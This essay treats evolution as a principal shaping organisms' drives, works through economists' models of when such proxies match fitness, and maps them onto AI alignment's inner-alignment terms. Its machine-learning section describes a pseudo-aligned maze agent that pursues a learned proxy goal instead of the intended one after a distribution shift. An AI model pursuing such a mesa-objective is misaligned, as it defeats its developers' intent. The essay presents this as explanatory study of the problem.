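# Evolution as principal, organism as agent: when a proxy goal tracks the true objective and when it comes apart

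## Genes as principal, organism as agent

The principal-agent picture of evolution is a way of explaining why living things have the goals they have. Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, yet hardly any animal pursues descendants as such. Animals pursue food, warmth, sex and safety, and people also pursue status and money. Economists who study the origin of preferences describe this as delegation, in which evolution is like an employer, the organism like an employee, and the organism's appetites like a contract. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, use the same example because training also selects a system by one standard, and the system may end up pursuing another. Researchers in both fields ask when a proxy, meaning any goal that stands in for the true objective, leads to the conduct the true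 objective calls for, and when it leads to different conduct.

### An employer who can choose the employee's tastes

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who usually knows things the principal does not. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, use the textbook example of a firm's owner and its manager. The manager knows the daily business far better than the owner does, and only he knows how hard he works. The owner sees profits, which are a noisy signal of effort because they can be high even when he is lazy and low even when he is diligent. He came to the job preferring a salary without the effort, and she cannot change that preference. She can only change what he is paid for, so she writes a contract, perhaps one that pays him a share of the profit, to give him a reason to act as she would like.

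When evolution takes the owner's place as principal, the agent still has private knowledge, such as where the food is today and whether a rival is guarding it. These conditions change too fast for selection to build in a fixed response, so individuals who can judge for themselves do better than automatons would. But here the principal has knowledge too, in the sense that past selection has left a record in the genes. Robson and Robalino give the example of a balanced diet. One individual may not notice its advantages in a lifetime of meals, but the experience of many generations of ancestors can show up as a taste for variety.

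Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, point out that this version of the principal-agent problem differs from those in conventional economics, most conspicuously because the principal shapes the agent's preferences. A business owner with that power would make the manager love profit instead of offering a share of it. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, calls this "remarkable control", and it extends to prescribing the agent's actions outright, as in a reflex.

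Despite this control, the principal, unlike an owner, cannot tell the agent anything. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, treat the difficulty of giving an organism an accurate prior understanding of the world as the most important constraint on evolution. In their example, if some individuals like carrots a little more than others, selection will retain whichever taste works best, however long the causal chain from carrots to surviving children. Building a brain that knows what vitamin A does for the body, and how that affects reproduction, also takes trial and error, but over a vastly larger space of possible designs. The information therefore has to take the form of a liking. Rayo and Robson give another example, in which mates with compatible immune systems appear to smell good, although nobody is born knowing that a mate's immune system should be compatible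 with their own.

Unlike an owner who can rewrite a contract every year, the principal here also cannot revise its design while the agent is alive. An animal keeps the same genes for life, and selection acts only through which animals leave descendants. Learning changes what an animal does, but it works with the rewards and aversions that the genes supplied.

The organism has no counterpart to the manager's wish for an easier life, because it had no interests before selection gave it some. Rayo and Robson describe the two parties as having parallel interests in the information that one of them cannot pass on. In models of this kind, behaviour falls short because one side or the other does not know something. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that an agent who fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world would do strictly better if its utility function (the scale on which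 it ranks outcomes) counted only its expected number of descendants and gave no weight to eating or sex. On their account, appetites are useful because real agents understand much less than that.

### Dawkins's programmers and Binmore's eyes

Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) popularized the idea that genes must give their instructions in advance. Genes act by directing the production of proteins, which is far too slow to steer an animal away from a pouncing cat. Dawkins therefore compared them to the programmer of a chess computer, who cannot suggest moves during the game and must equip the program beforehand with rules and general advice.

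Robson also uses chess to show what the advice might consist of. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine every combination of moves only a few moves ahead. Beyond that, it needed a score for each position, based on the pieces left and a summary of their arrangement. One can think of a piece's value as its average contribution to winning, estimated from many complete games. Winning is the objective, and the piece values are the proxy that lets the program choose a move now. An appetite for food plays much the same role for an organism whose reproductive success won't be determined for years.

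Robson credits the economist Kenneth Binmore with putting the matter in terms of principal and agent in *Playing Fair* (1994), and also refers readers to earlier pages by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987). Binmore describes the individual as mother nature's "eyes", observing local conditions that selection had no chance to respond to. Dawkins was mainly concerned with timing and Binmore with observation, but in both accounts the goals are set beforehand and the individual makes judgements on the spot. They differ on the principal, which is the genes for Dawkins and nature as a whole for Binmore. This difference rarely matters, since most genes spread by building bodies that reproduce well, but it does matter when a gene can gain at its bearer's expense.

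### Fitness, and two ways of answering "why"

The true objective is fitness, which means expected reproductive success. Rayo and Robson count offspring adjusted for quality, so a large brood that starves does not count for more than a small one that thrives. Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, gives the mathematical justification for using expected success. If each individual's luck is independent of everyone else's, luck averages out across the many members of a type. The type with the highest average number of offspring therefore eventually dominates the population, provided it escapes early extinction.

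Counting only an individual's own offspring would leave some behaviour unexplained. Jonathan Birch, in the review *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, describes a Brazilian ant, *Forelius pusillus*, some of whose workers seal the nest each evening from the outside. The cold kills them overnight, and their sisters are safer for it. Inclusive fitness takes care of such cases by also counting an individual's effects on the reproduction of relatives, each weighted by relatedness. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule of 1964 states when a sacrifice pays:

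r > c / b

Here c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their coefficient of relatedness. In a monogamous population without inbreeding, r is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Giving up one expected offspring is therefore worthwhile if it gives a full sibling more than two extra expected offspring, or a cousin more than eight.

None of this implies that the ant does sums or cares about its sisters' descendants. Biologists distinguish a proximate explanation, which gives the mechanism that produces a behaviour in the individual, from an ultimate explanation, which gives the reason selection favoured that mechanism. Robson reports that electrically stimulating one part of the hypothalamus, a structure deep in the brain, induces feeding, and that stimulating another part suppresses it. That is a proximate explanation of why an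 animal eats. The ultimate explanation is that ancestors who ate when they were hungry left more descendants. Both are correct and they do not compete. A drive, such as hunger or fear, is a proximate cause that exists for an ultimate reason, but that reason does not imply that the animal itself is trying to leave descendants.

### The same relation in machine learning

Most of AI alignment's terms for this come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Programmers specify an objective for a neural network instead of writing its behaviour line by line. A learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, then adjusts the network's numerical parameters step by step to improve its score on that objective.

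Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. The definition concerns how a system works, so good results alone don't show that it is an optimiser. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible parameters. In this role it is called the base optimiser, and the criterion it selects by is the base objective. The network it finds may itself run a search, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and picking one. Such a network is a mesa-optimiser (from the Greek *mesa*, "below", used as the counterpart of *meta*), and the criterion it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. Programmers don't write the mesa-objective, which is whatever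 objective happened to produce good scores during training.

Two gaps can then open. Outer alignment is the match between what the programmers intend and the base objective. Inner alignment is the match between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner gap with an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores, so nothing in training can favour one over the other. Then the agent enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it heads for the blue door, its objective was robustly aligned. If it competently makes its way to the red objects, it was only pseudo-aligned. (Had the programmers really wanted the agent out of the maze, and chosen doors as a rough measure of that, any trouble that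 followed from the choice would belong to outer alignment.)

The move to blue doors is a distribution shift, meaning that the system acts in conditions different from those it was trained in. The evolutionary counterpart is a move out of the ancestral environment, where selection shaped a drive. Samuelson's example is the taste for sweet and fatty foods, which was sensible in that environment but can be harmful in the modern one.

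Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to explain the distinction. Roughly speaking, evolution selects organisms for inclusive fitness. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that selection has already filtered. Humans also search for ways to reach goals, and few of them explicitly value how common their genes become, so they can do very badly by evolution's standard when they do something new, like deciding not to have children. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues add that the situation with evolution is more complicated. They call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, and they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Much of the later argument has relied on the example more heavily than these caveats justify.

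| | Economics of evolution | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| What does the selecting | Principal (nature, or the genes) | Base optimiser |
| Standard of selection | Fitness | Base objective |
| What selection produces | Agent (the organism) | Learned algorithm, which is a mesa-optimiser if it searches |
| What the product pursues | Utility function, including drives | Mesa-objective |
| Conditions of selection | Ancestral environment | Training distribution |
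| Intention behind the standard | None | The programmers' goal |

In the last row, outer alignment has no counterpart in evolution on this matching, because natural selection has no designer whose purpose fitness might fail to capture. (Some alignment researchers would match the rows differently.) The fourth row contains a less obvious difference. Hubinger and colleagues define inner alignment as a relation between two objectives, so there is already a gap between fitness and the goal of a creature that values food for its own sake. The economists look at the choices that result. For them, a utility function that differs from fitness may be what leads an ignorant agent to make the choices fitness requires. Someone can therefore accept that humans do not have fitness as their goal and still deny that evolution's design failed.

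### In what sense nature wants anything

The word "principal" suggests someone with wishes. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha (2018) uses the term "agential thinking" for applying concepts such as goals, interests and strategies from rational human agents to the rest of biology. This practice can be seen as plain anthropomorphism or as a natural and justifiable way to reason about evolution and its products. According to Birch, Okasha's verdict depends on what is treated as the agent. Organisms often qualify because their adaptations appear to serve one purpose. Natural selection does not qualify, since it is a process without a goal and does not reliably maximise any quantity except under restrictive assumptions.

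The organism can reasonably be called an agent, but the principal is a fiction. Rayo and Robson acknowledge this, calling their set-up a metaphor for the long-run outcome of an evolutionary process that they do not model. The literal claim is that individuals differ in heritable preferences, and those whose preferences lead to more surviving offspring come to make up the population. Samuelson and Swinkels state assumptions that let them replace this process with a single act of choice. In their model, the success of a preference does not depend on how common it is, and fitness has a single peak that a population can reach through a series of small mutations. Under these conditions, "nature chooses the best utility function" is fair shorthand for where the population ends up. Without them, the population may not have been maximising anything, and then it is unclear what objective a proxy would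 stand in for.

Treating genes as the principal is still a fiction. Okasha holds that the case for treating genes as agents is the same as the case for organisms, because both have adaptations that seem to serve a single end. Birch disagrees, and his view is more convincing. A flexible organism faces something like a real choice between options, but a gene does not. One gene variant spreads through a population while others become rarer, and people find this easier to picture as a decision.

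Even so, the gene's point of view can correct a mistake about what the objective is. Birch retells a case from Robson in which lottery A gives an organism 1 or 9 offspring with equal probability, and lottery B gives it 1 or 8. An individual that wants offspring should take A, which averages 5 to B's 4.5. But suppose that a single coin toss settles A for every bearer of the A-choosing gene at once, as a drought or a hard winter might, while each B-chooser gets its own toss. The B-choosers then multiply by about 4.5 in every generation. The A-choosers multiply by 9 in good generations and by 1 in bad ones, so their long-run growth rate is the geometric mean, the square root of 9 × 1, or 3 per generation. After twenty generations the B line will typically be about three thousand times larger, even though each of its members chose the lottery with the lower average. Birch describes this as a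 subtle conflict of interest between the gene and the organism. Expected offspring, the usual definition of the true objective, is therefore the right one only where individuals' luck is independent. Where a whole lineage shares the same risks, a drive that looks like a failure by that definition may be serving the genes well.

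## When a built-in drive produces exactly the choices fitness requires

When individuals' luck is independent, a drive has to be judged by expected offspring. Rayo and Robson prove that an animal can have some other goal and do no worse by that standard. In their model, an agent that values food for its own sake can make the best choice that all the available information allows, while an agent that values only offspring generally makes a worse one. Their paper is the strongest case that a proxy can be perfectly aligned with the true objective.

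### Two clues and four scenarios

In the model, fitness y depends on an action x and on an unobserved state of the world σ. Nature and the individual each have a clue to σ. Nature's clue, s, concerns whatever stayed constant over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food as a source of energy. The individual's clue, t, concerns local conditions. A hunter, for example, can see where the prey is, how strong it looks and what else there is to eat.

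Nature moves first and uses s to choose a utility function U. The individual then observes t and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Rayo and Robson compare that action with x*(s, t), the one that maximises expected fitness for someone who knows both clues. They call a utility function optimal if it leads the individual to choose x*(s, t) whatever the two clues are.

Nature's best choice of U depends on whether the individual also knows s and whether U can vary with t, which gives four scenarios. In the two where the individual knows both clues, nature can set U = y, because an individual who wants only offspring and knows everything nature knows will work out that food is worth having and how much risk to take to get it.

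Rayo and Robson don't think this describes people, since nobody is born knowing s. One of their examples, the attractive smell of mates with compatible immune systems, rests on shaky evidence. *Female-mediated selective sperm activation may remodel major histocompatibility complex-based mate choice decisions* (2025) found that women preferred the body odour of men whose immune genes resembled their own, and describes the evidence for the opposite preference as contradictory. The theory doesn't need this example, because it only requires some inherited likings, such as a taste for fat, to carry information that the individual lacks.

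Suppose next that the individual doesn't know s, but that nature can make utility depend on t in full detail. Nature can then attach a utility of 1 to the action x*(s, t) and 0 to everything else. The individual will always choose that action without having to infer anything, which makes it an automaton. Human utility varies with local conditions to some extent (a cold drink is pleasant to someone who is too hot). But a complete set of such responses would be immense, and Rayo and Robson speculate that this is why people did not evolve as automatons.

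In the last scenario, which they consider the realistic one, the individual doesn't know s and the utility function doesn't vary with t. Caring only about offspring fails here, because an individual who maximises expected offspring using only t will take the same action whatever s is. The best action changes with s, so for a given t, the individual's action can be best for at most one value of s. Nature therefore has to build information about s into the utility function.

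Robson and Robalino argue that an individual cannot make up for its ignorance by watching how many offspring each way of life produces, because a lifetime contains too few offspring. In their example, option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual who tries each once, commits to whichever did better and tosses a coin after a tie will commit to B a third of the time, a mistake that an individual born preferring A never makes. Counting only what follows the trial, the experimenters average about 1.56 offspring and the born A-choosers about 1.67. Starting from equal numbers, the A-choosers would outnumber the experimenters by about four to one after twenty generations.

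### The theorem

Rayo and Robson's main result is that, under certain assumptions, a utility function of this form is optimal:

U = y + α(x, s)

The added term α is the drive. It depends on the action and on nature's clue, but not on the state or the local clue, so nature can fix it before the individual is born. If the individual has several actions to choose, α is a sum of separate terms, one for each action.

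The assumptions are mostly about direction. A higher value of either clue must make higher states more likely. There must be diminishing returns to action, and a higher state must raise the return to each action. Doing more of one action must never lower the return to another. This last assumption is the most restrictive for an application to diet, because two foods that supply the same nutrient would violate it. (The theorem also requires the functions involved to be smooth.)

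These conditions are sufficient, but an optimal utility function may exist without them. Rayo and Robson show that if there are finitely many states and equally many possible local clues, some utility function will almost always reproduce the expected fitness of every action exactly. But that function may depend on the state in a complicated way, while the drive in the theorem doesn't depend on the state at all.

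The proof is short when there is only one action. Let m(x, t) be the marginal fitness of the action as the individual sees it, meaning the extra offspring that someone who knows only t would expect from doing slightly more of x. For any action x, let t(x) be the local clue that would have made x the ideal choice, given s. Rayo and Robson construct the drive so that its slope at x is −m(x, t(x)). The slope of the individual's expected utility, counting both fitness and the drive, is then

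m(x, t) − m(x, t(x))

At the ideal action, t(x) equals t, so the two terms cancel and the individual gains nothing from a small change. Below the ideal action, t(x) is lower than t, because the ideal action rises with the local clue. A higher clue makes a higher state more likely, and a higher state makes action more productive, so m(x, t) is the larger term and the individual wants to do more. Above the ideal action, the difference is negative and the individual wants to do less. Expected utility therefore peaks at x*(s, t) for every t, even though nature fixed the drive before the individual saw anything.

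An individual ignorant of s misjudges what a little more food is worth. The drive cancels that error exactly at the right choice, but doesn't have to cancel it anywhere else. Rayo and Robson require only that the best action have the highest expected utility, on the grounds that selection would never have favoured anything more. Many different utility functions can meet this requirement. They may lead to the same choices in the ancestral environment and different ones outside it, like the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" in the maze where every door was red.

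### A worked example

Suppose that x is the number of hours an animal spends foraging and σ is the best number for that day. Fitness falls with the square of the error:

y = −(x − σ)²

The two clues are independent noisy readings of σ. Nature's has variance vs and the individual's has variance vt, and apart from these readings nobody has any idea what σ is. Someone who knew both would take a weighted average, giving more weight to the more precise reading. The weight on nature's clue is

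λ = vt / (vs + vt)

and the ideal choice is λs + (1 − λ)t. The theorem gives a utility function that produces it:

U = y − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)²

The drive here is a dislike of straying from s hours, which the animal can have without knowing s as a fact about the world. The strength of the drive relative to the concern for fitness, λ/(1 − λ), equals vt/vs. If the animal's own information is three times as noisy as nature's, the drive should be three times as strong as the concern for fitness.

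If vs = 1 and vt = 3, then λ is 0.75 and the animal chooses 0.75s + 0.25t. Its expected loss, the average squared error, is 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75. An agent that cares only about fitness can use only t, so it chooses t and loses 3 on average, four times as much fitness as the animal whose goal differs from fitness.

On a day when s is 10 and t is 6, the animal forages for 9 hours. On its own evidence, 6 hours would be best, and the extra three raise its expected loss from 3 to 12. It keeps foraging because stopping at 6 would feel worse. But for someone who knows both clues, the extra three hours reduce the expected loss from 9.75 to 0.75. The animal expects those hours to leave it with fewer offspring, but on average they increase its offspring by the same amount.

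Rayo and Robson note that an individual with their utility function would sacrifice expected offspring for more food. A creature's willingness to make that trade therefore doesn't prove that its choices are bad for its fitness.

Rayo and Robson measure autonomy, the animal's room to follow its own judgement, by how strongly the ideal choice responds to the local clue, compared with the choice of an agent that has only that clue. In this example autonomy equals 1 − λ, or a quarter. If the individual's information were perfect, the drive would vanish and only concern for fitness would remain. If nature's information were perfect, the individual would do best to ignore what it saw and choose s.

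### Why a drive may be strong where the danger is small

The view that the strength of a preference matches how much the thing preferred contributes to fitness is "incomplete", Rayo and Robson wrote in the April 2013 abstract of their paper, because the individual's ignorance also matters. By the April 2014 revision, they were calling the view "inaccurate" and attributing the evolved preference to ignorance alone. The quadratic example fits the earlier wording better. If errors reduce fitness k times as much, the drive has to be k times as strong to produce the same choice, so importance to fitness still matters. Ignorance determines how strong the drive should be relative to the concern for fitness.

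Rayo and Robson illustrate the role of ignorance with a hiker on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, who faces polar bears and rivers. The hiker worries more about bears. Rivers are less dangerous per encounter, but the hiker has to cross so many that they pose the greater danger overall. According to the model, the bear is frightening because inherited information about large carnivores is more precise than anything the hiker could learn on the spot, and there are few good reasons to approach one. Nature leaves more of the decision about crossing a river to the individual, because there are many good reasons to cross and the hiker can see the current and depth.

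The story doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that fear merely tracks the danger of each encounter. A bear is more dangerous per encounter, so such a fear would also be stronger for bears.

Their second illustration concerns effort. Suppose that working x hours brings in σx and costs c(x), both measured in fitness. The optimal utility function then multiplies the cost of effort by 1/(1 − λ) and adds a direct liking for the activity, equal to λsx/(1 − λ). With λ at 0.75, the effort feels four times as costly as it is, and the liking compensates for the excess. Since λ can vary between tasks, exertion with the same real cost can feel harder in one task than in another. Rayo and Robson find it plausible that walking ten kilometres seems less of an effort with a magnificent view than on the way to work. They offer no measurements, and many other theories would predict the same thing.

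A concern with what other people are doing can arise in the same way. When a second individual sees the first one's choice, x₁, before making its own, it should take that choice into account, because the choice reveals something about what the first individual saw. With the variances used above, the second individual should choose 0.8x₁ + 0.2t₂, where t₂ is its own local clue, and a dislike of departing from its neighbour's choice will lead it to do so. The more precise nature's information is, the more weight the second individual should put on x₁. If nature had no information, that weight would fall to one half.

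Rayo and Robson connect this with experiments on rhesus monkeys that Michael Cook and Susan Mineka published in 1989. The monkeys had no inborn fear of snakes, but they readily learned to fear them after seeing another monkey act afraid of one. Teaching them to fear flowers the same way was much harder. The model explains this difference if inherited information about snakes is more precise than inherited information about flowers. It explains less well why the monkeys had no inborn fear of snakes, because precise inherited information should give even a monkey that has never seen another's reaction a strong drive to avoid them.

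A fruit fly experiment tests more directly whether selection weights information by its reliability. Aimee Dunlap and a colleague, Stephens, kept populations of flies in environments where the researchers controlled how reliable different stimuli were (University of Missouri–St. Louis [UMSL], 2014). Some populations evolved to learn about odour better than colour, and others the reverse, as their model had predicted. The experiment concerned biases in learning, so it doesn't show that selection tunes the strength of a liking as precisely as the theorem requires. It does show selection adjusting how much weight an animal gives to one kind of evidence, which is the process Rayo and Robson's argument relies on.

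### A changed world and a better-informed agent

Rayo and Robson claim that the mechanism is optimal for hunter-gatherers, but say it may no longer be optimal in vastly changed modern conditions, including contraception. They don't calculate how quickly it deteriorates in the quadratic example. The calculations below extend their work by using their formulas to do this, keeping vs = 1 and holding the drive at the strength that suited vt = 3, because genes don't change within a lifetime.

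Suppose first that the world shifts, so that the best action now lies a distance d from where nature's clue would place it, on top of the usual noise. The individual's own clue is as good as before. Since the animal still puts a weight of 0.75 on s, its expected loss becomes

0.75 + 0.5625d²

An agent that cares only about fitness never used s, so it still loses 3. The drive does better than this agent until d reaches 2, then does worse, and its loss grows without limit.

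For other variances, the break-even point is where d² equals vs + vt, which is also the variance of the gap between the two clues in the ancestral environment. A drive is therefore worth having until the shift exceeds the typical disagreement between inherited and local information. An individual couldn't easily detect a shift of this size from a single day, even if it knew s, because clues that far apart were common before the shift.

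Now suppose instead that the world stays as it was and the individual becomes better informed, so that vt falls below 3. The drive still holds the weight on t at a quarter, and the expected loss is

0.5625 + 0.0625vt

This loss falls as vt falls, so better information never makes the animal do worse in absolute terms. But the loss for an agent that cares only about fitness is vt itself, which falls much faster. Once vt is below 0.6, caring directly about fitness would do better than the drive. Averaging five independent readings of the original quality would be enough to bring vt below 0.6.

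| Conditions | Expected loss with the fixed drive | Expected loss caring only about fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral (d = 0, vt = 3) | 0.75 | 3 |
| Shift of d = 1 | 1.31 | 3 |
| Shift of d = 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Shift of d = 3 | 5.81 | 3 |
| Better information, vt = 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Better information, vt = 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Better information, vt = 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.1 |
| Shift of d = 3 and vt = 0.1 | 5.63 | 0.1 |

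A large enough shift makes a perfectly aligned drive harmful. Without a shift, a gain in capability, at least in the sense of knowing more about the state of the world, leaves the drive harmless but wasteful, because the animal gains far less from what it knows than it could. Whether that counts as a proxy failure depends on whether one compares the animal's gains with what it gained before or with what it could gain now.

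The most troubling result is in the last row of the table, where a nearly perfect view of the world reduces the loss caused by a shift of 3 only from 5.81 to 5.63. The animal can see almost exactly what fitness requires, but it chooses something else because its tastes still pull it towards s.

A drive can cope with unfamiliar surroundings as long as the relation it encodes still holds, so not every change in the environment is a shift in this sense. In a foraging model by Robson and Robalino, an individual divides its time among several foods and chooses where to look for each. Its rate of producing offspring depends on how much of each food it obtains. Evolution has had time to adapt the individual's tastes to how the foods contribute to offspring, while the individual knows the chance of finding each food at each location. If its inherited taste for combinations of foods matches their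 effect on reproduction, it will choose the best locations and the best division of time. It will still do so if the food moves, provided that it can observe where the food has gone, but a change in a food's effect on reproduction would lead it to choose badly, because its tastes are its only guide to that effect.

Contraception, for example, changed the relation between sex and offspring. In the 2014 revision, Rayo and Robson predict that people in modern times make systematically biased choices, and apply the model to the demographic transition, the fall in fertility that accompanied rising incomes.

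Capability and shift are harder to separate outside the model. The individual in the quadratic example can learn about the world but can't change it or gain new kinds of action. Real people gained the knowledge to invent contraceptives, and that gain in capability produced a shift in their world. Other models, in which an agent that pursues a means as an end does disastrously badly, make different assumptions about which actions are available and what those actions use up.

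### What a single choice leaves out

The individual in Rayo and Robson's model makes one decision and never learns what nature knew. If it did learn this, perhaps by studying nutrition, and kept its drive, it would count s twice, once in its beliefs and again in its tastes. Again extending the model, with vs = 1 and vt = 3, it would choose 0.9375s + 0.0625t, and its expected loss would rise from 0.75 to 0.89. Learning something true would therefore do it a small amount of harm. An agent with the same knowledge and no drive would lose only 0.75.

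Real animals also collect evidence throughout their lives. *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments* (2025) models organisms that disperse at birth into patches that are either dangerous or safe. They inherit a prior, meaning an initial estimate of how likely each kind of patch is, and observe cues for 5, 10 or 20 periods before adulthood. In a model like this, the inherited information is a belief, which weakens as contrary evidence builds up. Rayo and Robson's drive, by contrast, is as strong after twenty cues as after one. If selection could produce beliefs as easily as tastes, animals would cope with a changed world much better than the quadratic example suggests.

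Learning can partly make up for missing beliefs. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) considers an individual that must discover by trial which of several options is best, without knowing the odds of any of them. If its utility reflects the expected number of offspring each outcome produces, it can choose optimally in evolutionary terms by following a simple rule of thumb that involves no beliefs about probabilities. Such an individual can adapt quickly to odds that none of its ancestors faced, although the value it places on each outcome still depends on its genes.

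Another limitation is that Rayo and Robson's agent values y as well as its drive, although hardly any animal seems to pursue offspring as such. They answer that the split isn't unique, because fitness is a function of the action and the state, so the same utility function can be written without mentioning offspring. The animal then doesn't need the concept of offspring, but something in its utility still has to respond to the state as fitness does. If it had only the drive, it would choose s every time and ignore what it saw. Its expected loss in the worked example would be 1 + d², which is worse than 0.75 even with no shift, and worse than the fitness-only agent's loss of 3 once d exceeds about 1.4. An animal driven purely by appetite, with nothing to make it respond to results, would therefore be more fragile than the one in the theorem.

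The exact result also depends on two generous assumptions, that nature can choose any utility function and that the individual draws flawless conclusions from t, so its only defect is not knowing s. Samuelson and Swinkels instead study an agent that processes its information imperfectly, and even the best available drive leaves some of that agent's mistakes uncorrected.

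## When a drive is only the best available correction for poor judgement

The agent in Samuelson and Swinkels's model makes a single decision, whether to accept or reject an option such as a chance to eat. It then either succeeds, meaning that it lives long enough to reproduce, or fails. It succeeds with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. These probabilities vary from one occasion to the next. For example, a drought makes it riskier to go hungry, and a jealous rival makes it riskier to eat.

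The agent never sees p or q, only a noisy signal about each. It turns both signals into estimates using the same fixed rule, so unlike a perfect reasoner, it can't trust one signal more than the other, even if that one is far more reliable.

The agent values success at 1 and failure at 0. Accepting also gives it a utility of y, whether it then succeeds or fails. This is the drive, the pleasure of eating as distinct from its benefit. Samuelson and Swinkels ask which value of y gives the agent the best chance of success.

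### Correcting the close calls

Let Δ be the true difference in success probability, p − q, and let δ be the difference the agent perceives. Ideally the agent would accept whenever Δ > 0, but it actually accepts whenever y + δ > 0.

Consider the occasions on which δ is exactly −y. The agent is then indifferent, and a slightly larger y would tip it into accepting. Whether that helps depends on what accepting is really worth on those occasions, which is E(Δ | δ = −y), the average true difference when the perceived difference is −y. If this is positive, a larger y would raise the agent's chance of success, and if it is negative, a smaller y would. At the best y, neither change helps:

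E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0

This is Samuelson and Swinkels's Proposition 1. It assumes that when accepting looks better to the agent, it is on average no worse in reality. Small mutations in y can then reach the best value step by step.

The best y is zero only if E(Δ | δ = 0) = 0, meaning that when two options look equally good to the agent, they are equally good on average. The agent can be badly wrong elsewhere and still need no drive. For example, if it mistakes an excellent option for a good one, it still accepts, so the error does no harm. A small change in y affects only choices between options that already looked nearly equal to the agent, so a drive has to correct the errors in those choices.

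One of their examples makes this concrete. Suppose that p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and that the agent sees it perfectly. Rejecting always succeeds one time in three, but the agent's signal about q is pure noise, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it takes this signal at face value. If the agent perceives a difference of t, then p must lie somewhere between t and 1 or, when t is negative, between 0 and 1 + t. In both cases p averages (1 + t)/2. Subtracting the true value of q gives

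E(Δ | δ = t) = (1 + t)/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 + t/2

Putting −y in place of t and setting the result to zero gives y = 1/3.

In the same example, an agent without the drive succeeds 50% of the time and an agent with it succeeds 52.5% of the time. An agent that knew q was always 1/3 would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the best possible drive recovers four ninths of the success lost to noise. The drive also causes some mistakes. If p is 0.1 and the noisy signal about q is 0.3, an agent without the drive rightly rejects the option, while an agent with it accepts. The drive is still worth having because it prevents worse mistakes, such as rejecting an option with p at 0.6 because the signal about q was 0.8. In Rayo and Robson's model, by contrast, the drive produces the ideal choice every time.

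Selection cannot improve the choices of an agent with no drive by changing the rule it uses to turn signals into estimates, as long as higher signals still give higher estimates. Under any such rule, the agent accepts exactly when the signal for accepting is the higher of the two. A different rule could change how large a drive the agent needs, and with some rules it needs none, but only for one value of q. Under the face-value rule, the best drive is 1 − 2q, which is 2/3 when q is 1/6, zero when q is 1/2, and negative (an aversion) when q is higher still. An agent that uses one rule across many such situations will need a drive in nearly every one.

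### Right on average and still in need of a drive

In the example, the agent underestimates the advantage of accepting by 1/6 on average, but the best drive is 1/3. This matches the agent's error in close calls, where accepting looks worse by 1/3 but is actually no worse.

Correcting the agent's average error can even push its choices in the wrong direction. Suppose that the true difference averages 0.1 + 0.5t when the agent perceives t, and that the agent typically perceives an advantage of 0.4. The true advantage is then typically 0.3, so the agent overestimates the option. But the best y is 0.2, which makes the agent favour the option even more, because the agent underestimates it when the choice is close.

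In another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the agent's estimates of p and q are both right on average, but it still needs a slight aversion to accepting. Both probabilities average 1/4. The agent sees p accurately, and p is usually low but occasionally very high. Its signal about q never goes above 1/2, so an option with a very high p never looks equal to rejecting. Among the options that do look equal, p averages only about 0.18, so the aversion (a y of about −0.06) improves the agent's chances.

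The less informative an agent's impressions are, the stronger the drive has to be. If the 0.5 in the earlier formula fell to 0.1, the best y would rise from 0.2 to 1. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't go without blinking for more than a few seconds. Blinking is partly under conscious control, but nobody is likely to have reliable information that it would be better to stop.

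Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, agree that a drive fills a gap in the agent's predictions, but they say it compensates exactly for the agent's misjudgement of an action, which is true only at the point of indifference. They also attribute to Samuelson and Swinkels the claim that how much an animal likes something is unrelated to how much it contributes to fitness, and they argue against it, partly with a simulation. Samuelson and Swinkels don't claim this. They expect choices with a large expected value to usually carry a large utility, and give the urge to flee from dangerous animals as an example.

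Korb and Brumley also object that the economists have the wrong target, because they count an individual's own offspring instead of inclusive fitness and so cannot explain altruism. This is a fair criticism of how the model defines success, but the derivation doesn't depend on that definition. If Δ is the difference in inclusive fitness between sharing food with a sister and eating it alone, the best liking for sharing satisfies the same equation. The objection matters more when someone uses such a model to decide whether a drive has failed. For example, the ants that seal their nest from the outside and die in the cold would seem to have a disastrous drive if we counted only their own offspring.

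### Why a steak on the table is hard to refuse

People find a salad less attractive when a steak is grilling nearby, and they find cashews easier to leave alone in the pantry than on the coffee table. Samuelson and Swinkels show that preferences like these can be good design, even though they look irrational because a steak that one doesn't eat contributes nothing to fitness.

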